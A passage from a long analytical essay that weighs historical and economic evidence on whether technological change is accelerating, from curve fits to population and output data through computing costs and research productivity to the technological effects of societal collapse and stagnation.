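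The comparison of land masses is better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the mechanism separately from the overall trend. But it covers only five cases, and the land masses differed in more than size. Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain part of the difference in density. The comparison also cannot show how strongly population affects the number of new ideas. Twice as many people might produce twice as many ideas or only a quarter more, and the five land masses would rank in the same order either way.

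If Kremer's mechanism is broadly right, more output used to mean more people, and so more inventors. That feedback weakened once parents stopped using higher incomes to have more children. Machines able to do research could restore it, since factories can turn output into more machines. A defender of continued acceleration can therefore regard the slowdown since the 1960s as an interruption.

### One curve or several

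That defence assumes that a single process operated throughout the record. Researchers who have fitted curves to the record disagree about whether one did, even for the same centuries.

*Hominid evolution* (2010) finds that a single hyperbola is a fairly good approximation from the palaeolithic to modern times. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) uses three hyperbolas rather than one, with changeovers around 27,000 BC and AD 510, and describes growth as beginning to depart from the third around 1950. By contrast, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds ordinary exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with the population growing by a factor of 2.7 about every 2,800 years. Had that continued, there would be about 0.2 billion people today. In that account, growth then became super-exponential and switched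 to a faster regime around 1693. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, similarly dates the hyperbolic phase only from about 1700.

Part of the disagreement comes from the method. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) recommends plotting the reciprocal of population, 1/N, because a hyperbola then becomes a falling straight line. It argues that many people see a slow phase and a fast phase in what is really one smooth curve. This is a fair warning, since any hyperbola looks flat and then steep on an ordinary chart. But the reciprocal plot makes recent changes hard to see. With N in millions, a population of 4 million gives 0.25, while the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900 give 0.0006. On a plot that starts in 10,000 BC, everything since the Industrial Revolution falls in a thin strip at the bottom, and the earliest estimates,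 which are the least reliable, determine the slope.

Those early estimates are very uncertain. Growth by a factor of 2.7 every 2,800 years would have multiplied the population by twelve between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, but McEvedy and Jones have it rising from 4 million to 14 million, a factor of only 3.5. Nobody took a census, so scholars infer these numbers from traces such as settlement remains, or from how many people a given way of life could feed, and then fill the gaps with smooth growth. A curve fitted to the result will partly reflect the scholars' own smoothing. Estimates of ancient output are even less certain, because they are usually an uncertain population figure multiplied by a guess at income per head.

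The economist Robin Hanson (2000) read the record as a series of jumps. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he found that a combination of a few exponential curves, each with its own fixed growth rate, fit two million years of estimated world output well. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since the rise of industry. The first change made growth about 280 times faster and the second 60 times. If another change of similar size followed, the doubling time would fall to between three weeks and three months. Hanson has suggested that machine intelligence could bring this about, and that the economy might then double at least every quarter and possibly every week. The pattern supports such a projection only weakly, as Hanson acknowledged in the paper, since two past jumps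 are very little to extrapolate from.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) again treats growth as a single process, but adds random shocks. A plague or a lucky century has lasting effects in this model, because a richer or poorer world starts the next period from a different level. Earlier fits treated such events as deviations from the curve that had no effect on what came after. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and simulated many possible futures. Output reached infinity in almost all of them, with a median date of 2047, though individual paths got there a decade or more earlier or later.

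Roodman also tested how well the model predicted each period when fitted only to earlier data. The Industrial Revolution came faster than predicted, and growth in recent decades has been slower. Errors in both directions would be expected if the industrial take-off had been a separate event, but a single noisy process could also produce them. He did not believe output would become infinite, and took that result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output in the same kind of model could also collapse.

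Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had found that population and economic output both pointed to the same date, around 2052. They noticed that population growth had peaked about 80 years before it, in 1970 on their figures, and concluded that the world was probably already in transition to a new regime. The projected dates are fairly close together:

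| Fit | Record used | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | population, past 2,000 years | 2026 |
| Yakovenko | population since about 1700 | 2030 |
| *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* | population since AD 510 | 2037 |
| *Hominid evolution* | population since the palaeolithic | about 2040 |
| Roodman | world output since 10,000 BC | 2047 (median) |
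| Johansen and Sornette | population and output | 2052, give or take 10 years |

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all six use overlapping data and their dates depend heavily on the steep rise between 1700 and 1960. Five of the six also appeared after the population had begun to deviate from the trend they extrapolate.

Ben Garfinkel (2020) made the most thorough case against the single hyperbolic curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the figures for ancient times are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up gradually before the modern era. Without them, the data show only that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it, which either one exceptional transition or a hyperbola would explain. He also pointed out that growth has not kept rising in recent decades, whereas a hyperbola would require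 it to.

Garfinkel seems right that the ancient data can't support the conclusions that curve-fitters draw from them. But his argument doesn't undermine the case for feedback between people and ideas, because Kremer's comparison of land masses supports it without depending on the shape of the world curve.

On the single-curve reading, human-level machines that took the place of the missing extra people would restart the old feedback, and the growth rate would keep rising until something else limited it. History directly supports the second claim, that the rate would go on rising, only on this reading. Even then, it does not show how soon the next limit would come.

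On Hanson's reading, the rate would make one enormous jump and then stay at its new level. That strongly supports the first claim, but goes against the second for as long as the new mode lasts. It is unclear how long it would last. Hanson estimates that each past mode multiplied world output a few hundred times, or about eight doublings, which would take only two years at one doubling every three months. If a series of still faster modes followed, the jumps would add up to acceleration.

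If the Industrial Revolution was instead a single event with causes of its own, the long record gives no particular reason to expect another jump. Forecasters would then have to base their expectations about machines on studying the machines and the research they do.

### Charts of milestones

Some writers measure the pace of history by listing important events and checking whether the gaps between them shrink. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, from the origin of life to the personal computer. On logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies by ten, the points fall close to a straight line, with shorter gaps nearer the present. To answer the charge that he had chosen events to fit his law of accelerating returns, he added a chart combining fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*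 and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Much of this material came from Modis.

Using other people's lists guards against one author's bias but not against a bias that all the authors share. All of them are likely to favour recent events, for the reasons Sandberg gave, and the chart's design makes that bias look like a trend. A historian might name one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is 90 per cent of the earlier event's age, so the points form a straight line on the chart. A historian who made the same kind of list in 1850 would get the same line, ending in 1850. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection to Kurzweil's chart in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*.

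The Russian physicist Alexander Panov used about twenty turning points, beginning with the origin of life some 4 billion years ago and including the rise of agriculture and industry. He found that each phase between them was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. If phases kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many would fit into a finite time. After a phase of 40 years, the next would last 15 and the one after that less than 6, and all the later phases, including those two, would take 24 years in total. Panov estimated that this end point would come in 2004, give or take 15 years, which put the latest date in his range at 2019.

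The historian Andrey Korotayev later reanalysed both series and got dates of 2027 from Panov's and 2029 from the one that Modis and Kurzweil used. He read these as dates when the pace of change would peak and start to fall rather than explode. This turning point is the third of Sandberg's early meanings of "singularity".

Modis had reached a similar view by a different method. To turn dates into amounts of change, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all his milestones were equally important. If the gap halves, the added complexity must double. Recent milestones therefore count as larger jumps because they are closer together in the list, so any bias in the list also biases the measure of complexity.

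He then fitted a logistic curve to the running total and found its midpoint near the end of the twentieth century. He preferred that curve on the general grounds that growth in nature runs into limits and complexity should too. On his curve, milestones become rarer from about now on, while on an exponential they keep getting closer together. The data cannot show which curve is right, because even at the midpoint the two differ only by a factor of two. That difference is easy to miss in a record that covers billions of years and depends on which events its compiler chose to include.

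## Records of individual technologies and of research productivity

The record of a single technology, unlike a list of milestones, tracks the same quantity year after year, such as the cost of a calculation, the speed of an airliner or the yield of an acre of maize. These records cover decades instead of millennia, and each describes only a small part of technology. But they show whether the percentage rate of improvement has risen, and economists have also worked out how much research the improvement took for some of them.

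### Two centuries of computing

Kurzweil and Vinge drew much of their evidence from computing, which has one of the longest careful records. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected the price and performance of 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. He measures speed relative to a person with pencil and paper who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Progress was slow at first. In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that its adding machine made a clerk six times faster. By 2006 the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation had fallen to about one seven-trillionth of its cost by hand.

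Nearly all of that fall came after a sharp break that Nordhaus dates to about 1944, as electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 with a narrower measure, the cost of central processor performance. The table converts both results into yearly growth in computation per dollar.

| Period | Growth per year | Source |
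|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 0.6% | Nordhaus |
| 1945–55 | 57% | Nordhaus |
| 1955–65 | 53% | Nordhaus |
| 1965–75 | 44% | Nordhaus |
| 1975–85 | 24% | Nordhaus |
| 1985–95 | 110% | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | Nordhaus |
| 2000–05 | 57% | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2005–15 | 23% | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–22 | 3% | Coyle and Hampton |

Growth in computing clearly sped up twice, around 1945 and around 1985. The first rise came during the most destructive war in history, so destruction does not always slow a technology down. When Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, he had good reason to think that computing was accelerating, since growth after 1980 had been about twice as fast as between 1945 and 1980. Growth has slowed a great deal since the book came out.

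The figure of 3 per cent probably exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them, which times single tasks in the arithmetic that scientific programs use, computation became more expensive after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI may have pushed up the price of suitable machines. The other three benchmarks give growth of about 9 per cent a year. Graphics processors (GPUs), which now do most AI work, also improved faster, by 39 per cent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022. Coyle and Hampton had no figures for how much computing people did on each type of chip, so they combined the two under three different assumptions. Growth after 2015 ranges from 4 to 21 per cent a year, but under all three assumptions it is slower than in the decade before.

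### Sixty-two technologies

Computing might be a special case. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including aluminium, beer, transistors and solar panels, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past year, they fitted several proposed laws to the data available by then and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened next.

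Two simple laws did almost equally well. One is a general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. The other comes from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The two give similar forecasts because production itself usually grows exponentially. If

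cost = B·e^(−mt) and total production x = A·e^(gt)

then cost is proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law.

Wright's law and Moore's law differ, however, on what machines could achieve. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20 per cent, and cumulative production doubles every three years, cost falls by about 7 per cent a year. If automated factories made it double every year, cost would fall by 20 per cent a year under Wright's law but still by about 7 per cent under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, progress could also slow without any collapse. When a factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before, so cost falls more slowly. It is not possible to tell from the 62 records which law is right, because production grew exponentially in almost all of them.

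The Second World War is a better test, because governments raised weapons output abruptly. François Lafond and colleagues studied it in 2020. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports that they found growing experience and the passage of time each explained roughly half of the fall in costs. On that evidence, faster production would speed up improvement, but by less than Wright's law predicts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) also notes that Wright's original work covered only better ways of making a fixed design. It left out new designs, where more intelligent machines might help most.

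Singh and colleagues cover far more technologies with a less direct method. Patents cite earlier patents, and among about 30 technologies with good data on their performance, the fast improvers tended to have patents near the centre of this citation network. They used that relationship to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 fields, which together contain 97 per cent of the five million American patents they examined. The average estimate is 19 per cent a year, but a few very fast fields, mostly in software, pull it up. More than 60 per cent of the fields improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year. The estimate is 7 per cent for packaging, 9 for electric motors, 14 for combustion engines and 43 for semiconductor devices. The full range runs from about 2 per cent, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 229 per cent, for the management of computer networks.

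The typical rate holds roughly steady in both collections, which is weak evidence against general acceleration. Singh and colleagues assume that each field's rate is constant, so their estimates could not reveal a change. Nagy and colleagues used mostly short series, and they mention other work that found super-exponential improvement in information technology over longer periods.

Technology as a whole can also appear to accelerate when no single field does. If two fields start at the same level and improve by 5 and 40 per cent a year, their average performance grows by 22.5 per cent in the first year but by 38 per cent in the eleventh, because by then the faster field makes up nearly all of the total. Measures of economic output are less prone to this effect, since people often spend little on things that have become very cheap.

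### Chips and airliners

Growth in the number of components on a chip slowed even while Moore's law held. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number was doubling every year. The doubling time then lengthened to 18 months and later to two years, as *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts. Annual growth therefore fell from 100 per cent to 59 per cent and then to 41 per cent.

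Until about 2004, smaller transistors also used less power, so designers could fit more of them on a chip without making it hotter. When this relationship, called Dennard scaling, ended, designers could no longer keep raising the clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second) without overheating the chip. The typical machine in Nordhaus's data ran ten times faster in 2000–06 than in the 1990s. But Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004, and in 2024 the company sold one that could reach 6.2 billion, a rise of only about 2.5 per cent a year.

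Designers responded by putting several processors on one chip. This helps with jobs that can be split into parts, but much less with a single long calculation. Coyle and Hampton found that gains in speed on single tasks began to slow around 2005, while total throughput kept improving at its old pace until about 2015.

Growth in transistor density has slowed as well. The chip manufacturer TSMC began mass production of its "2-nanometre" chips at the end of 2025. By the company's own figures, they hold about 15 per cent more transistors in a given area than the generation of two years earlier, whereas Moore's law would have required 100 per cent. Manufacturers now make much of their progress by using more silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, up from 80 billion in its 2022 predecessor, but it consists of two joined chips, each with only 30 per cent more transistors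 than the older one. Progress has also become more expensive. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, Rock's law states that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years.

Airliners stopped getting faster much earlier. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. If speed had kept growing at that rate, airliners would now fly at some 20,000 kilometres an hour. The current Boeing 787 cruises at about 900. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster takes much more fuel. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was expensive to run, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. Designers worked on reducing fuel consumption instead. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new airliners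 burned about 45 per cent less fuel in 2014 than in 1968 to carry the same load the same distance, an improvement of little more than 1 per cent a year.

Heat, air resistance, cost and regulation slowed these technologies while civilisation carried on. Kurzweil replies that a new technology then takes over, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that he expects each S-curve to be steeper than the last.

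The history of computing supports the first part of this reply. Vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and microprocessors replaced separate transistors. But growth did not speed up each time. Transistors and microprocessors both arrived between 1945 and 1985, yet growth in computation per dollar slowed from 57 to 24 per cent a year over that period. The later move to GPUs kept growth well above what central processors alone would have given, without restoring the rates of the 1990s.

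No faster successor to the subsonic airliner has lasted. A defender of Kurzweil's law could answer that video calls are the successor, since they let people meet across the world almost instantly. This answer has some merit, but if any fast technology can count as the successor to any slow one, no slowdown could count as evidence against the law.

### More researchers for the same growth

A steady rate of improvement tells us little about how hard people had to work for it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this with a simple ratio:

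research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is spending on research divided by the pay of highly educated workers, so that a rise in salaries does not look like a rise in effort. The growth rate is the percentage improvement in performance. Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers keep a technology improving exponentially for ever.

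Their data contradict it almost everywhere.

| Case | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% |
| Seed yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| Reduction of deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| American firms, on average | about 10% |
| Whole American economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

A decline of 5 per cent a year halves research productivity every 14 years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their figures for firms are less reliable than their case studies, but research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms sampled.

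The whole-economy figure is also evidence against Kurzweil's reply that new fields keep overall progress easy even if research gets harder within each field. New fields may have kept growth going, but they have not made it easier to achieve. If they had, total factor productivity should have grown much faster as research expanded. Research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth is lower now than it was then, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

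Some of the decline may have other causes. The research blog Nintil points out that including Intel makes the fall in chip research productivity much steeper. Intel may have become worse at research than its competitors. Bloom and colleagues used an estimate from around the middle of their range, so removing Intel would weaken the result without reversing it. Researchers can also duplicate one another's work. If ten teams race to solve the same problem, nine of them may add little, and output per researcher falls even though the problem is no harder. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research productivity may have fallen partly because the research expanded so quickly.

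Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more basic objection, asking why a constant percentage gain should be the benchmark. In absolute terms, chip research has become far more productive. Going from a thousand transistors to two thousand adds a thousand, while going from a billion to two billion adds a million times as many. Even with 18 times the researchers, each one now adds over 50,000 times as many transistors as before. Absolute gains are a reasonable measure of what a researcher contributes, but percentage gains are the right measure for judging acceleration.

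In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. Harder biology is only one possible explanation. A new drug also has to improve on the good ones already on the market, many of which have become cheap, and regulators demand more evidence of safety after each scandal. Discovering promising molecules faster would do little about either problem. Scannell and others later found that the decline had stopped around 2010, so the law does not describe a permanent trend.

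### Counting inventions and citations

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. This rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had dropped to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the level of 1600, and Huebner projected that it would return to medieval levels by 2024. He also found that American patents per head had peaked in 1915.

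Kurzweil replied that the list of innovations was arbitrary. The engineer Eric Drexler preferred to track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, and noted that only some have grown exponentially. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines and large technical systems, where people who compile such lists do not notice it.

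Huebner also divides by population, so his figure can fall while the total number of innovations rises. Seven innovations a year per billion people comes to about four a year for the population of 1600 but about 45 for the population of 2005. The figure is a rough measure of research productivity, and its decline is consistent with the results of Bloom and colleagues. It does not show that technological change peaked in 1873.

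Smil's case for the 1880s, which Bostrom used against Kurzweil, rests on the importance of the inventions rather than their number. In that decade Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, Charles Parsons built his steam turbine, and Nikola Tesla patented an electric motor that ran on alternating current. Karl Benz built a car with a petrol engine, Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves, and two young chemists separately found a cheap way to make aluminium. People still depend on most of these. But the comparison is bound to favour the 1880s over the 2020s, because people have had 140 years to see how important the older inventions are and almost no time to judge the newer ones.

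In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive Over Time* (*Nature*, 2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to measure the disruptiveness of 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. A work's score moves towards 1 when later papers cite it without citing the sources it built on, because it has probably replaced them. The score moves towards −1 when later papers cite it together with its sources, because it has probably extended them. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field, and the average for patents fell similarly from 1980. However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of publications grew enormously.

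At least part of the decline in disruptiveness comes from flaws in the data. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues reported that many database records had no reference list, although the original documents usually did. A work with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because the database cannot link later works to its sources. These faulty records are more common in the early years, so the average starts too high and falls as the databases improve. Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to this error, but Park and his co-authors answered that a decline remains after correcting for it. Reference lists have also grown longer, so later authors are more likely to cite one of a paper's sources, which lowers that paper's score. The fall in disruptiveness is therefore weaker evidence than the rising cost of chips and drugs.

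### Productivity across the whole economy

Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) is the best-known account of a general slowdown. Gordon estimates that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, then by 0.6 per cent until 1994. Growth recovered to 1.0 per cent over the next decade and fell to 0.4 per cent between 2004 and 2014. Reed College's *Case of the Day* describes a slowdown in rich countries generally that began after about 1973 and lasted some two decades.

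Gordon's explanation is that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century changed nearly every part of life, and could do so only once. Electric light, running water and the car transformed homes, work and travel. Computers, in his view, mainly changed communication, entertainment and the handling of information. He expected the weak growth to continue, partly for reasons that have little to do with technology, such as an ageing population and the end of the long rise in schooling.

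Other economists expect the benefits of computers to arrive late. Factories took decades to reorganise their work around electric motors, and the fastest productivity growth in Gordon's record came forty years or more after the inventions of the 1880s. Coyle and Hampton lean towards this view. They found that computing power kept getting cheaper through the productivity slowdown, and concluded that firms lacked the skills and organisation to make good use of it. If they are right, even rapidly improving machines might raise productivity only slowly at first.

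Poor measurement could also hide some of the growth. In official statistics, American chip prices fell by about 6 per cent a year between 2000 and 2005, while Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of processor performance fell by 36 per cent. After 2015 both figures were about 3 per cent. Correcting this error would raise growth most in the earlier, faster period and make the later slowdown look sharper. But when David Byrne and colleagues counted transistors instead of performance, they found a smaller boom in the 1990s and a milder slowdown afterwards than the official figures show.

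The United States economy has shown no rise in the rate of technological change for half a century, although computers improved by many orders of magnitude in that time. Whatever caused the slowdown, it was not a collapse of civilisation. A year or two of good figures would not show that the slowdown had ended, because the revival of the 1990s lasted about a decade before growth fell back.

### What a jump in research effort would bring

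Growth can hold steady while research productivity falls, provided that research effort rises just as fast. In the chip industry, the number of researchers doubled about every ten years and the growth per researcher halved in about the same time, so chip density kept doubling every two years. If the industry had stopped adding researchers, the rate of improvement would have halved in about 14 years, assuming that difficulty kept rising with each gain in density as it had before.

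Machines able to do research could increase research effort much faster than hiring can. The history of computer chips gives a rough idea of what would follow. In the four decades after the early 1970s, chip density doubled about 21 times and the effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, so that effort doubled with about every five doublings of density. The calculation below assumes that AI multiplies the effort by ten overnight and then holds it there, and that ten times the researchers make discoveries ten times as fast.

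| Years after the jump | Doublings of density per year | Total doublings since the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4.3 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 16.6 |

After 13 years the rate is back where it started, although chips are about 10 doublings ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Transistors could not shrink that much, so the table shows only the effect of rising difficulty. Crowding among the new researchers would make the first jump smaller.

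The same arithmetic gives a smaller gain for the economy as a whole, where the 23-fold rise in research effort accompanied roughly a tripling of total factor productivity. If productivity is growing by 1 per cent a year, a tenfold jump in effort would at first raise that rate to 10 per cent. The rate would then gradually return to 1 per cent over about 25 years, by which time productivity would have roughly doubled. These calculations extrapolate from human researchers to machines, which might find some problems much easier than people do.

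A single large increase in research effort would thus raise the rate of technological change, consistent with the first claim, but the rate would then fall again even if civilisation did not collapse. The rate would keep rising only if effort grew faster than the difficulty of research, which economists describe with β. If chip density doubled five times a year, the difficulty of chip research would double every year, and so would the effort needed to maintain that pace.

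## Societies that stagnated, collapsed or restrained a technology

Historians have proposed examples of societies that almost stopped inventing while keeping their cities and government, and of societies that gave up a useful technology by choice. Either kind of example would count against the claim that only collapse can slow technological change. The table also includes two collapses, because the claim depends on collapse slowing technology.

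| Case | Type | Where | How long | What stopped or slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of the Western Roman Empire | Collapse | Western Europe | Several centuries | Many crafts, trade, large buildings |
| End of the Aegean Bronze Age | Collapse | Greece and Crete | About 400 years | Writing, palace crafts |
| China after the Song dynasty | Stagnation | One very large country | About 500 years | Invention in general (disputed) |
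| Tasmania | Stagnation and loss | One island | Thousands of years | Some tools and skills |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Restraint | One country | About 250 years | Military guns |
| Nuclear power | Restraint, in part | Most rich countries | Since the 1970s | One source of energy |
| Human germline editing | Restraint | Nearly worldwide | Since about 2015 | One use of one technique |

No case is both worldwide and general, so none can settle the matter alone.

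### What collapse did to technology

Roman smelters released lead when they extracted silver from ore, and winds carried some of it to Greenland, where it settled in the yearly layers of snow. Joseph McConnell, Andrew Wilson and colleagues (2018, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) traced this lead through an ice core from 1100 BC to AD 800. Lead levels were high under the early emperors, dropped at about the time of the Antonine plague, which began in 165, and did not recover for more than 500 years.

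Shipwrecks follow a similar pattern. A. J. Parker's 1992 catalogue lists about 1,200 wrecks from the Mediterranean and the Roman provinces, and most date from between 200 BC and AD 200. Part of the later fall in numbers may be due to a change in packaging. Wooden barrels became more common under the empire, and they rot or float away, whereas a cargo of clay jars leaves a mound on the seabed that divers can find.

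Buildings are more direct evidence that people lost skills. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), describes how tiled roofs, good pottery and low-value coins disappeared from ordinary life in much of the West. The decline was worst in Britain, where potters stopped using the wheel and builders stopped using mortared stone. When Benedict Biscop founded a monastery at Wearmouth in 674, he had to bring masons and glassmakers from Gaul. Even in Italy, no dome matched the Pantheon's span for about 1,300 years.

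Lead levels and shipwreck numbers reflect how much people mined and traded, which can fall while their knowledge stays the same. Lead levels can also fall because mines run out. The drop in lead came three centuries before the last western emperor was deposed in 476, so economic activity had shrunk long before the state fell. Whether invention slowed as well depends on how inventive Rome had been. The historian Moses Finley argued in 1965 that the ancient world produced few new techniques. If he was right, the collapse lowered the level of technology without reducing its rate of growth by much. Later archaeologists, including Wilson, have found far more watermills and mining machinery than Finley knew of.

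Historians also disagree about how much of a collapse the fall of the western Roman Empire was. Since Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971), many have preferred to call it a transformation, with continuity in religion, law and learning. Ward-Perkins wrote partly to oppose this view. Both sides can be right, since learning could continue while material living standards fell. A bishop in sixth-century Gaul, for example, could read Virgil but have a worse roof than his great-grandfather had.

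Technology continued to develop outside the former Western Roman Empire. The eastern half of the empire completed the great church of Hagia Sophia in 537 and lasted until 1453. People in China were printing by the eighth century, and papermaking spread through the Islamic world. The West later overtook Rome in some fields, and Domesday Book recorded about 6,000 mills in England in 1086.

Greece lost writing at the end of the Aegean Bronze Age. Around 1200 BC fire destroyed the palaces at Mycenae, Pylos and other centres, and their script, now called Linear B, disappeared. Greeks did not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet some 400 years later. Linear B was vulnerable because few people could use it. A few dozen scribes, who kept accounts for the palace, wrote the surviving tablets from Pylos. Once the palace was gone, nobody needed the accounts. Fresco painting and seal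 carving also disappeared.

Eric Cline, in *1177 B.C.* (2014), attributes the wider crisis of that period to a combination of drought, earthquakes, invasion, revolt and the failure of trade. Bernard Knapp and Sturt Manning (2016) are more cautious, because neither the climate records nor the destructions are dated precisely enough to show which came first. The "dark age" that followed also now seems less severe than it once did. At Lefkandi, on Euboea, people of the tenth century BC constructed a building almost 50 metres long and buried their dead with goods from the Near East. Egypt survived in a weakened state, Cyprus kept its own writing, and ironworking spread through the region during these centuries.

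### Tainter's falling returns

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a general explanation of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, roads and rules, all of which take resources to maintain. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less for the same resources. Eventually further complexity takes more resources than it returns, and people have little reason to support it and few reserves for a drought or an invasion. As Bostrom summarises the theory, societies that fail to scale back at that stage face collapse.

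Rome is Tainter's main example. Each conquest brought in treasure only once, but Rome then had to pay a garrison every year. After the victory over Macedonia in 167 BC, Rome could stop taxing its citizens' property, but by the third century AD it had run out of rich neighbours to conquer and still had long frontiers to defend. The emperors covered the shortfall by putting less silver in the coins, which went from nearly pure under Augustus to less than 5 per cent silver by about 270.

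Complexity has no agreed unit, so it is hard to check whether its returns had fallen before a given collapse. The eastern Roman empire was at least as complex as the western one and lasted almost a thousand years longer. Tainter answers that it was richer, and that in the seventh century it simplified its army and administration instead of collapsing. But a theory that allows a society under strain either to collapse or to simplify does not predict much.

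If Tainter is right, a slowdown comes before collapse and can cause it, which counts against the view that only collapse can cause a slowdown. He extended his argument to modern research, where he saw falling returns in patents and medicine, much as Bloom and colleagues later did for chips and crops. Bostrom considers whether limits on social complexity could produce a plateau rather than a collapse. He doubts it, because the technologies he has in mind may not need a society much more complex than today's.

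### Why the record says little about a global collapse

Bostrom observes that every known collapse was local, which limits what these cases can show about a worldwide one. Britain got its masons back because Gaul still had some. After a worldwide collapse, no other region would still have the lost skills, so the loss could last longer. It could also be shorter, since survivors would have libraries and machinery to study, which the people of post-Roman Britain mostly lacked. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a collapse that humanity would survive but that would permanently prevent it from rebuilding civilisation. Vinge was less sure. He asked whether full recovery was even possible, and said that "we know almost nothing" about cycles of disaster and recovery, because there is only one history to observe.

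A great loss of life does not by itself amount to a collapse, and the largest well-recorded disasters did not stop technology. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, yet Gutenberg was printing with movable type about a hundred years later. Vinge remarks that the plague makes "barely a nick" in a chart of technology against population.

Tainter thought that no modern state could collapse alone, because its neighbours could take it over or prop it up, so the next collapse would have to be global. This is a reasoned guess about something that has never happened. The historical cases support the narrower claim that collapse can destroy techniques for centuries in the region where it happens.

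### China after the Song

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), the Chinese printed with movable type, made gunpowder weapons and steered ships by compass. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated in the 1960s that China was producing some 125,000 tons of iron a year by 1078, about as much as all of Europe in 1700. Specialists have since questioned the figure, which he inferred from tax records and other indirect evidence. In the 1090s the official Su Song completed a water-driven astronomical clock in a tower at Kaifeng. Invaders took it after capturing the city in 1127, and the court in the south never managed to build another.

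China had about 100 million people around 1100 and more than 400 million by 1850. It remained one of the richest and best-governed places in the world for much of that time, but it produced far fewer major inventions than before. This contradicts Kremer's model, which predicts that a larger population will produce more inventions.

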